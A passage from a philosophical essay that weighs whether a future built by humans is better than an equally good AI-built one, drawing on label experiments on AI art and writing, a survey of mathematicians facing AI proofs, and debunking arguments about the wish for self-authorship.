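Suppose 1,000 people read about both futures. 600 say the human-built one is better, 300 say the two are equally good, and 100 prefer the AI-built one. The researchers then ask the 600 whether people in the AI-built future would be just as safe and happy, and 400 say no. Those 400 haven't accepted the description, so their answers are about danger or boredom. That leaves 200 people whose preference might be about authorship, and some of them may be thinking of individual scientists rather than humanity. The researchers also need to check the 300 who rated the futures equally, since some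 may think the AI-built future is safer and that this makes up for the loss of authorship.

The researchers would also have to decide whether each person reads about both futures or only one. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues suggest in *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* that studies of art contradict one another partly because some ask people to compare works and others don't. Similarly, people who saw both futures might favour the human-built one, while people who saw only one might rate it the same whoever built it. The comparison might help people notice something important, or make them feel that the only difference they can see must matter.

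### The same work with a different label

Psychologists' experiments with art come closest to comparing human-made and AI-made achievements that are otherwise identical. In a typical label experiment, everybody sees the same picture or reads the same poem, but the researchers tell some people that a human made it and others that AI did. Any difference in average ratings must therefore come from what people believe about who made the work.

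In early studies, people preferred art they believed humans had made. *Defending humankind* (Millet and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments in which 1,708 people liked the same artwork less when they thought AI had made it. They saw it as less creative, and so felt less awe. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* (Horton and colleagues, 2023) found that people also considered art less valuable when it was labelled as AI-made, and rated works made by a human and an AI together in between.

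Raj, Berg and Seamans ran a much larger set of studies, and *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 preregistered experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants. According to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, telling readers that AI had been used lowered their ratings by an average of 6.2 per cent. A poem that would have scored 5 out of 7 would get about 4.7. The researchers tried to shrink this penalty by changing the story's perspective and making the AI seem more human, but nothing worked reliably.

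Saying that a person had written the story with AI as a tool did not help either. The researchers tried this with both AI-written stories and award-winning stories by humans, according to PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. This conflicts with the in-between ratings that Horton and colleagues found. If authorship comes in degrees, a writer who gets some help should lose only some of the credit. Many readers seem to apply a harsher standard, under which any help from AI spoils the work. People who judged history that way might be disappointed even by a future in which humans chose every goal and AI only assisted.

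The newest overview of experiments on visual art is de Rooij's (2025) meta-analysis, *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, which pools the results of many studies. An AI label had a small negative effect on how people saw basic features such as colour (six studies) and on their emotional responses and liking (27 studies). It had a moderate negative effect on judgments of meaning (26 studies), which include how profound a work is and how much skill it took.

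The effect varied widely. It was weaker among younger people, and de Rooij, quoted in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* (Dolan, 2026), says it nearly disappeared in some settings. De Rooij compares it to the anxiety photography caused in the nineteenth century and thinks it may be temporary. Raj and his colleagues also leave open whether the penalty they found will last, since they finished collecting data in June 2024. A preference that fades within a generation would be poor evidence that authorship has lasting value, though it could also fade because people get used to a real loss.

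De Rooij also cautions that many experiments describe AI as an artist working alone, whereas real artists mostly use it as a material. This makes the experiments weaker evidence of how gallery visitors will react. But AI does work alone in the AI-built future, so these unrealistic descriptions are more useful for the matched futures.

AI models, like people, favour writing labelled as human. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals (2025) gave 556 people and 13 AI models passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and GPT-4's versions of them. Some passages were labelled correctly, some wrongly and some not at all. The bias towards human authorship was 13.7 percentage points among the people, enough to turn an even split between two passages into about 64 to 36. It was 25.8 points in a second study, where AI models judged writing by AI models. Haverals thinks the models learned this bias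 from human culture during training. They presumably have no loyalty to our species, so a learned association between "human" and "good" can be enough for a label to change preferences.

### Is a lower rating a mistake?

Psychologists usually call these effects a bias, which comes close to assuming that who made a work doesn't matter to its value. If an original painting can be worth more than a perfect copy because of who painted it, as Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think, people who lower their rating on learning that AI made a picture may be responding to a relevant fact.

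De Rooij's results give some support to both sides. The label had its largest effect on judgments of things like skill and creativity, which partly concern how a work was made, so it is reasonable to revise them after learning who made it. But a picture's colours don't depend on who painted it. If people find them less vivid after reading "AI", the label has distorted what they see, and it may have distorted their other judgments too.

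Even when readers reasonably rate AI-labelled work lower, their reasons might have nothing to do with humans as such. *Know Your Author* (2026) suggests that an AI label could reduce enjoyment because readers assume the text took seconds to generate. If so, they care about effort, and might be just as unimpressed by a poem that a human wrote in ten minutes. Raj and his colleagues found that authenticity explained part of the effect they observed. A reader may want a poem about grief to come from someone who has grieved, which rules out today's AI but also many humans.

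We therefore learn most from label experiments about the relationship between one person and one work. We learn little about groups, since researchers almost never ask whether people would mind if their own nation's poets gave up writing, and even less about humanity. Researchers could learn more about humanity by adding a third label, "written by a visitor from another star". Readers who rated the alien's poem as highly as a human's would show that they wanted a mind behind the poem but didn't mind whether it was human.

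One survey resembles the story of the archive on the Moon, in which people learn that visitors planted the scientific revolution. For Scientific American's *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist*, researchers asked people to name their favourite work of art and then imagine learning that AI had made it with no human involvement. About 62 per cent said they would like it less, 32 per cent said their feelings wouldn't change, and nearly 5 per cent said they would like it more. This design holds quality fixed unusually well, because people already loved the work. But they were predicting how they would react to an unpleasant surprise, and nobody asked whether they would like a favourite they believed was AI-made more after learning that a human had made it.

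### Beauty as a sign of a human maker

When people aren't told who made a picture, they are more likely to guess that a human made it if they like it. In 2024 Scott Alexander posted 50 pictures on his blog, 26 of them AI-made, and asked his readers which were which. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers of 11,123 people. The median respondent got 60 per cent right, only a little better than chance. Respondents judged their own favourite picture to be human-made 76.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.6 per cent for the same pictures among everyone else. Chen and colleagues estimated the gap at 22.1 percentage points after adjusting for differences between people and between pictures. The gap was positive for all 50 pictures.

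There are at least two ways to explain this. People may enjoy a picture more because they already believe that a human made it, or they may infer from their enjoyment that a human made it. The second explanation would be a problem for any study of the matched futures. If people treat excellence as a sign of human work, a reader who is told that AI built a civilization may imagine a worse one, even if the description says it is as good as the human-built one.

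Many people who disliked AI art in general still liked particular examples. Among those with the most negative opinion of it, 47 per cent picked an AI-made favourite, not far below the 52 per cent expected if they had picked at random. Many of them believed a human had made it. Like a man who doesn't know his friends are false, they were wrong about something they cared about, but Chen and colleagues' data can't show whether being wrong was bad for them.

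### Discoveries and cures

A patient with cancer is unlikely to refuse a drug because AI discovered it. Usefulness may matter so much in medicine that hardly anyone thinks about whether a human or an AI made the discovery. Human origin could still have value, but less than staying alive.

An experiment could separate how useful people find a discovery from how much they appreciate it as an achievement. Researchers would describe the same drug and trial results to everyone, but tell half of them that a human team found the drug and half that AI did. They would then ask whether people would take the drug, how proud they felt that it existed, and how great an event in human history its discovery was. Both groups might be equally willing to take the drug but differ on the other two questions. Label experiments on art can't do this, because a poem's usefulness can't be separated from how much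 people appreciate it. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on a cure or a scientific discovery, so we don't know whether the preference for human poems extends to them.

### Mathematicians in the autumn of 2026

Mathematicians already face this question, as AI has begun to prove theorems they hoped to prove themselves. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October. Almost all answered before OpenAI's mass release of mathematics papers on 6 October.

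The most widely reported result is that 69.9 per cent of respondents said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) gives further figures from the survey's charts, including that 76 per cent expected AI to make it harder to get a tenure-track job. These figures are about careers and don't show whether respondents prefer mathematics made by humans. Someone could leave the field for lack of jobs while thinking a theorem is just as good when AI proves it, and someone with a secure post could stay while mourning the end of human mathematics.

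Another survey question, about how respondents would feel if AI solved a problem they had worked on, bears more directly on authorship. Of the 264 who answered, 86 would be very unhappy and only 6 very happy. But respondents weren't asked how they would feel if a human rival solved it first, so the 86 may dislike being beaten by anyone, not by AI in particular. Romero also reports that 77 per cent felt less motivated to do research because of AI. They may believe that human proofs no longer matter, or just fear wasting two months on a problem that AI might solve overnight.

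The written answers are more informative about what people value. One respondent had published a couple of papers that were essentially write-ups of proofs found by AI. The respondent thought the results were nice and would help on the job market, but was "not proud of them". Worries about jobs can't explain this, because the papers improved the respondent's job prospects. The response seems to reflect a concern with authorship, though individual rather than collective authorship.

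Another compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. You can cross it and trust every plank, but you have never touched the rock of the valley and don't know why the bridge had to go there. Before AI, this person added, you could usually find someone who had walked the path, and understanding spread from them through the community. This concern is about a group, but it is mainly about understanding, which the matched futures contain in equal amounts. It would support human authorship only if a community has to find some of the proofs itself to keep its understanding.

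Others disagreed. One respondent was fairly relaxed about AI taking over, saying "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine." A few thought it parochial to worry about mathematics when AI might determine whether humanity survives.

Brandenberger and colleagues don't present the survey as rigorous science. It spread through departmental email lists and word of mouth, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. Mathematicians are also an unusual group, since they chose a career in solving problems and have more to lose than most people if AI solves them all. We can't infer what humanity prefers from their answers, but the answers do show that some people who know the work well are sorry not to have done it, even when the result pleases them.

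### Paying to decide for oneself

Authorship can mean choosing the direction of work as well as doing it. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) measured how much people will give up to make a choice themselves. Each participant could make a decision that affected both their own and a partner's earnings, or delegate it to the partner. More effort by the partner would raise the chance of success, and participants stated the minimum effort they would require to delegate.

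At that level of effort, participants should have been indifferent between deciding and delegating. The researchers turned each option into a lottery with that option's chances and payments, and later asked participants to value the lotteries without any decision attached. If deciding had no value of its own, the two lotteries should have been worth the same. On average, participants valued the delegation lottery about 17 per cent more, which means they had been turning down better prospects to keep the decision for themselves.

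This is better evidence than a survey because people gave up money. It also separates the value of deciding from the value of the outcome, as the matched futures are meant to do for history. But it measures a person's wish to make their own choices, and someone who would pay to choose her own investments might pay nothing for one vote in eight billion on the direction of civilization.

### Rules that a group chose

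Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (*Institutions and Behavior*, 2010) had participants play a game in which each could cooperate with a partner or exploit them. Groups of four then voted on whether to penalise anyone who exploited a cooperative partner. A computer either followed the vote or picked a rule at random, and everyone learned which had happened.

People cooperated more under a penalty their group had chosen than under the same penalty imposed by the computer. Groups that vote for penalties might already be more cooperative, so the researchers compared people who had voted the same way, which was possible because the computer overruled votes at random. The difference remained.

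So a rule can work better because a group chose it. This is instrumental value, which a welfarist can welcome without caring about authorship. Some of the effect also has a more ordinary explanation. If you learn that your group voted for the penalty, you have reason to expect the others to cooperate, so it is safer to cooperate yourself. To show that people value choosing their rules for its own sake, the researchers would have had to ask whether participants preferred a chosen rule to an imposed one that worked equally well. The participants were also strangers in groups of four, so the experiment can't show whether people feel the same about rules for a whole species.

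### Choosing to be governed by AI

Many people would rather let an algorithm decide for them than let a stranger do so. Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?* describes a 2024 experiment in which either a human or an algorithm would redistribute money among the participants, so neither option let them govern themselves. Most preferred the algorithm, but people were happier with the decisions when humans made them. The researchers suggest that people expect an algorithm trained on many judgments about fairness to represent what is fair better than one person. If so, the participants chose the algorithm for its results, and their lower satisfaction afterwards is a little like the lower ratings for AI-labelled poems.

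Surveys about real governments have a similar problem. In 2021 IE University in Madrid reported that 51 per cent of the Europeans it surveyed would give some seats in their national parliament to an algorithm. Their answers may reflect their opinion of their politicians more than their opinion of self-government. Reactions also depend on how much power the AI would have. In a survey about imagined futures, described by PsyPost, people generally approved of supportive systems such as health monitors and city planners, but tended to see AI that made political decisions by itself as a severe threat. Feeling threatened is a worry about security, however, and the matched futures are equally secure.

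A better question would stipulate that AI and elected parliaments would pass exactly the same laws. Researchers could, for example, ask Kenyans to rank their own parliament, a foreign parliament and an AI on that assumption. Those who put their own parliament first and were indifferent between the other two would value Kenya's self-government. Only those who also preferred the foreign parliament to the AI would show any attachment to government by humans.

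## Whether psychology undermines the wish for self-authorship

Suppose researchers ran the missing survey on the matched futures, and nine in ten people said the human-built one was better. A sceptic could accept this result but reply that evolution and habit have made people like being in charge, so they would say this whether or not it was true. This is a debunking argument, which holds that a belief is unsupported because its cause would have produced it even if it were false.

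### How a debunking argument works

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the general form, which applies to authorship like this:

1. People believe that collective self-authorship is valuable for its own sake because of some cause, such as a need for control.
2. That cause does not track the truth about what is valuable.
3. So their belief is unjustified.

A coin flip is the simplest example of a cause that doesn't track the truth. Another is the love of a mother who would admire whatever her son did.

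The first premise requires a cause that leaves no room for good reasons, because every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with its truth. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, but that doesn't count against relativity. Kahane mentions a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if this is right, Marx may have later found good reasons for his views, and a critic would still have to answer them. Debunking arguments are strongest when people have no further reasons to give and can only report an intuition. Many people are in this position when asked why it matters who built the future.

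Evidence that people believe in the value of self-authorship for bad reasons would weaken their justification for that belief. The belief might still be true. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, compares letting evolution shape our values to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which might get there, but only by luck. A sceptic therefore needs a separate argument to show that self-authorship has no value.

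Street supports the second premise by comparing two explanations of why people think they should look after their own children. One is that they really should, and ancestors who could recognise such truths did better. The other is that ancestors who felt this way raised more surviving children, whether or not the feeling was correct. Street prefers the second because it explains as much without assuming that there were independent truths about value for our ancestors to detect.

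Street argues against the view that some truths about value don't depend on anyone's attitudes, and Kahane thinks debunking arguments work only if this view is right. Someone who thinks authorship matters because people care about it on reflection can therefore set aside the second premise, since on their view there is no independent fact that people could be wrong about. But they should still ask whether they would go on caring if they learned that they only liked what they were used to.

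### Control, craft and loyalty

An animal that can choose where to feed and when to flee will often do better than one that can't, so evolution may have favoured animals that liked having options. In the 1970s the psychologist Charles Catania found that pigeons preferred having a choice of keys to peck over having a single key, even when both options gave the same food. Street counts similarities between our values and other animals' behaviour as evidence that natural selection has shaped those values.

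This could explain why people pay to make their own decisions, but it is a weaker explanation of the wish for humanity to direct its history, since none of our distant ancestors had any say in that. The sceptic could reply that people have extended a concern for control over their own lives to the whole species, and that extending a concern doesn't justify it. Kahane makes this point with the example of a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Someone tells him that his backyard isn't special, so he should count all the grass in the world, but if counting the grass in his backyard is pointless, so is counting the rest.

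Kahane also reports a suggestion by the philosopher Roger Crisp that is closer to collective authorship. Crisp thinks we value accomplishment apart from pleasure only because early societies that valued it did better than those that didn't. This might also explain why people value their group's achievements as well as their own. Crisp's explanation is a conjecture, though, and Kahane warns that evolutionary explanations of this kind lack most of the evidence they would need. He adds that a debunker may not need the exact story, as long as some story of this kind is much more plausible than one in which people detected the truth.

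People may also overvalue what they have made. Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely named this the IKEA effect in 2012. In one experiment, people folded paper frogs or cranes and then bid for them with their own money. They offered an average of 23 cents for their own work, while other people offered 5 cents for the same objects. Other people offered 27 cents for experts' origami, so the amateurs valued their own creations almost as highly as others valued the experts'. In further experiments, the effect faded when people failed to finish the object or had to take it apart.

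That last result is a little like the regret people feel about humanity's unfinished projects. But the IKEA effect is about things people made themselves, and nobody reading about the matched futures built either of them. The sceptic could appeal instead to respect for effort, which Arielli (2024) also suggests may lower people's opinion of AI-made works. Respect for effort would explain a preference for the human-built future, but it would also explain a preference for a future built by a slow and struggling AI.

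The sceptic needs group loyalty to explain why people care about work that other humans did. In the 1970s the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues found that American students wore more clothing with their university's name on it after its football team had won. The students were also more likely to say "we" when describing a win than a defeat, though hardly any of them had played. People who say "we discovered DNA" may similarly be borrowing status from Francis Crick and Rosalind Franklin, and they would have less to borrow if AI made all the discoveries.

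Loyalty is the best of these explanations for the collective part of the wish, but it doesn't clearly favour human work over AI work. Fans of a football club cheer for players from anywhere once the club has signed them. Richard Sutton, who suggested regarding AI systems as part of humanity, could be just as loyal as someone who wants to keep AI out of science. The sceptic still has to explain why most people would include only humans in their team. If a defender only claims to be on humanity's side, as Bernard Williams did, showing that she is loyal doesn't undermine her position.

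### Attachment to the familiar

Everyone alive has grown up in a world where humans do most of the important work. Perhaps people prefer the human-built future because it is more like the world they know.

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested a similar explanation of why people refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine. He asked students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had taken place inside one, and then asked whether they wanted to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education gives the results for three versions of the story:

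| What students learned about their real life | Share who wanted to leave the machine |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54 per cent |
| They were in a maximum security prison | 13 per cent |
| They were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50 per cent |

Half the students De Brigard surveyed said they would stay in a simulated life rather than leave for a luxurious real one. If people refuse to plug into an experience machine mainly because they value reality, most of the students should have wanted to leave. De Brigard concluded that people are reluctant to give up the life they have, even if it is virtual. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025), he adds that they may also be avoiding risk.

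Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, reports that only 24 students answered each version, so the difference between 54 and 50 per cent is a single student. The low figure for the prison is harder to attribute to chance. Weijers also suggests that people may stay for their relationships, since leaving the machine could mean losing everyone they know. He asked 140 Americans whether it would be best for them to enter a machine permanently, and 42 per cent said yes. When he told another 101 that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own, this rose to 68 per cent. Wanting to be with your family is a much better reason to stay where you are than liking whatever you are used to.

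Another of Weijers's experiments suggests how much familiarity matters. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84 per cent of his participants refused to plug in when they read Nozick's original story. He then asked people to choose for a stranger who had already spent half her life in a machine, so that both options were equally familiar to her, and 55 per cent chose the machine. Of the total shift of 40 percentage points, Weijers attributes 12 to making the options equally familiar, 12 to choosing for someone else, and 16 to removing irrelevant details from the story. Familiarity seems to influence the choice, but it explains less than a third of the shift, and 45 per cent of people still chose reality for the stranger.

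These experiments show that people can mistake an attachment to what they know for a belief about what is valuable. None of them was about who built a civilization, so they don't show that people make this mistake when they prefer the human-built future.

### Reversing the history

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) offer a way to check for this mistake. They describe an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar and could then swap. About 90 per cent kept what they had, though about half would be expected to prefer the other gift. Bostrom and Ord allow that the students might have grown fond of their mugs, which wouldn't be irrational. They reserve the term "status quo bias" for cases where people wrongly judge an option to be better because it is already in place.

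Bostrom and Ord's test is for people who think that changing something in one direction would be bad. We ask them whether changing it in the opposite direction would be bad too. If they say yes, they need to explain why the present level happens to be the best one. The main example is intelligence. People who think it would be bad to make everyone cleverer rarely think it would be good to make everyone less clever.

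We can apply the test to the share of civilization's work that humans do. Someone who thinks it would be bad for AI to take over mathematics presumably doesn't want people to go back to doing long division by hand, so they need a reason to think the present division of labour is the best one. They could reasonably answer that proving theorems develops the mind more than long division does, but they would have to apply that standard consistently, even to work that machines already do.

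A more radical version reverses the whole history, so that benevolent AI has always run civilization. It taught people to farm, wrote their first laws and invented their vaccines, and they have lived well. Now it offers to let them build the rest themselves, and everyone knows the results will be equally good either way. Would it be better if they accepted?

If someone says yes, and also prefers the human-built future in our own case, familiarity is a poor explanation of their view, because they favour human authorship even where it would be new. But a need for control or loyalty to their species might still explain it, so the test rules out only one of the sceptic's explanations.

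The answer may also be a less enthusiastic yes. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, points out that people give a possible gain only about half the weight of an equal loss. Handing the work to AI feels like a loss in our world, while taking it on would be a gain in the reversed world. Someone who would mourn human science in our world but find the offer only mildly attractive in the reversed one may value authorship to some degree, but give it twice that weight when they stand to lose it.

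Suppose someone would leave the work to humans in our history, but to AI in a reversed history where AI began the projects and humans would be the ones taking over. They seem to favour whoever is already doing the work, which is a reason to suspect status quo bias, but not proof. People who care about unfinished projects have a good answer, since they believe that how something came about affects its value, and AI began the projects in the reversed history. Bostrom and Ord mostly set that view aside. Perfectionists can't give this answer, because if difficult human achievements are good wherever they occur, they should be just as good in the reversed history.

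If someone is indifferent in the reversed history, they don't think that human authorship always makes a future better. They may still think it does in our case because humans started the work, but if they can't give a reason like that, familiarity becomes a more likely explanation for their preference.

People might also turn down the offer because they picture themselves failing at it, even though the story rules this out. We could avoid this by borrowing Weijers's idea of a stranger with a divided past. On a distant planet, humans and AI have always taken turns running civilization for a century each, and have done equally well. The last turn has just ended, and the inhabitants have decided to stop alternating. We then ask readers whether it is better for humans or AI to run civilization from now on. Neither answer preserves the status quo, and readers have no friends there to lose.

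Even then, a preference for the human-built future might not show much conviction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "freebie problem" in choices between two equally pleasant lives, only one of which is in touch with reality. Anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality matters should choose the real life, because they give up no pleasure by doing so. Likewise, if two futures are matched, someone who is only 2 per cent confident that authorship has value, and sees no value in having AI do the work, should still choose the human-built one.

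### How far belief should move

A debunking explanation can weaken the evidence without removing it. Suppose you start with a 0.3 probability that collective self-authorship has value for its own sake, and a 0.9 probability that people will prefer the human-built future if it does. If you then learn that they do prefer it, how much you should change your mind depends on how likely that preference would be if authorship had no such value.

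If you would otherwise expect the preference with a probability of only 0.3, your belief should rise to about 0.56:

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.27 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 0.56

Now suppose the evidence about control, loyalty and familiarity convinces you that people would probably have this preference anyway, with a probability of 0.8. Then your belief should rise only to about 0.33:

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 0.33

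If the preference were equally likely either way, your belief would stay at 0.3. It wouldn't fall to zero, because learning that evidence is worthless only returns you to the belief you held before you had it.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement. The sceptic has to show only that people are about as likely to have the preference whether or not authorship is valuable, not that everyone would have it anyway. The defender has to explain why people would be more likely to have the preference if authorship were valuable. One possible explanation is that people who think carefully about achievement tend to notice what is good about it.

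The calculation also shows why a large majority may add little evidence. If a million people share a preference because they all inherited the same instinct, their agreement isn't a million independent pieces of evidence. Kahane quotes Derek Parfit making this point about attitudes that evolution has given everyone. Parfit thought it was still an open question whether such an attitude was justified.

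### What else the argument would undermine

A welfarist who uses evolution to debunk the wish for authorship may end up debunking welfarism too. Evolution even more obviously explains why people think pain is bad and pleasure is good, since animals that didn't mind injuries wouldn't have survived long. If an evolutionary origin is enough to discredit a belief about value, it also discredits this one, which is the welfarist's reason for caring about the quality of people's lives.

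The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have faced this objection. They argued that evolution undermines the view that we should give special weight to ourselves and those close to us, but not the principle of universal benevolence. In *Evolution and impartiality*, Kahane (2014) replies that if their argument succeeds, we must also give up our conviction that suffering is bad. If we can save that conviction, their argument against partiality fails.

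The welfarist could reply that some beliefs survive scrutiny better than others. Someone with a toothache seems to have direct evidence that pain is bad, whereas nobody has direct evidence that it is good for humans rather than AI to discover things. This reply is sensible, but it relies on the badness of pain rather than on a general rule against beliefs that evolution has shaped. Street would also doubt that careful thought can filter out evolution's influence, because we have to judge some of our values by others that evolution has also shaped.

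Sceptical intuitions have causes too. People who buy almost everything they use from strangers may have stopped caring who made it. Someone who earns a living by building AI has a motive to think that nothing important will be lost when it takes over. Selection can also create a false consensus within a profession. Kahane cites Tim Mulgan's suggestion that philosophers agree about the experience machine partly because students who find the example unconvincing rarely go on to become philosophers. Companies that build AI may likewise attract people who don't much mind AI replacing human work.

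Such explanations don't show that the sceptics are wrong, any more than a need for control shows that the defenders are. If both sides' intuitions are unreliable, neither side can use them to justify moving far from its initial view. The 0.3 in the calculation needs support too, because if it came from an intuition, someone could try to debunk that as well.

The defender's best reply may be an argument that doesn't start from the wish for humans to be in charge. Bradford argues that achievements are valuable because they exercise will and reason. Someone who has never wanted humanity to make its own history could accept this and conclude that a future with more human achievement is better. But the argument still depends on judgments about examples, such as the novel that Jones writes while his life falls apart. If Crisp is right about why we value accomplishment, those judgments are open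 to debunking too.

Kahane speculates that if we removed every evolutionary influence from our values, we might have to replace our present attitudes to pleasure, pain, health and death with an especially elevated form of perfectionism. He says the result looks "more Nietzsche than Singer". Loyalty to our own species would be one of the first things to go, and some perfectionists need it to justify preferring human excellence to AI's. The result may therefore be less helpful than it seems to people who value great collective achievements.
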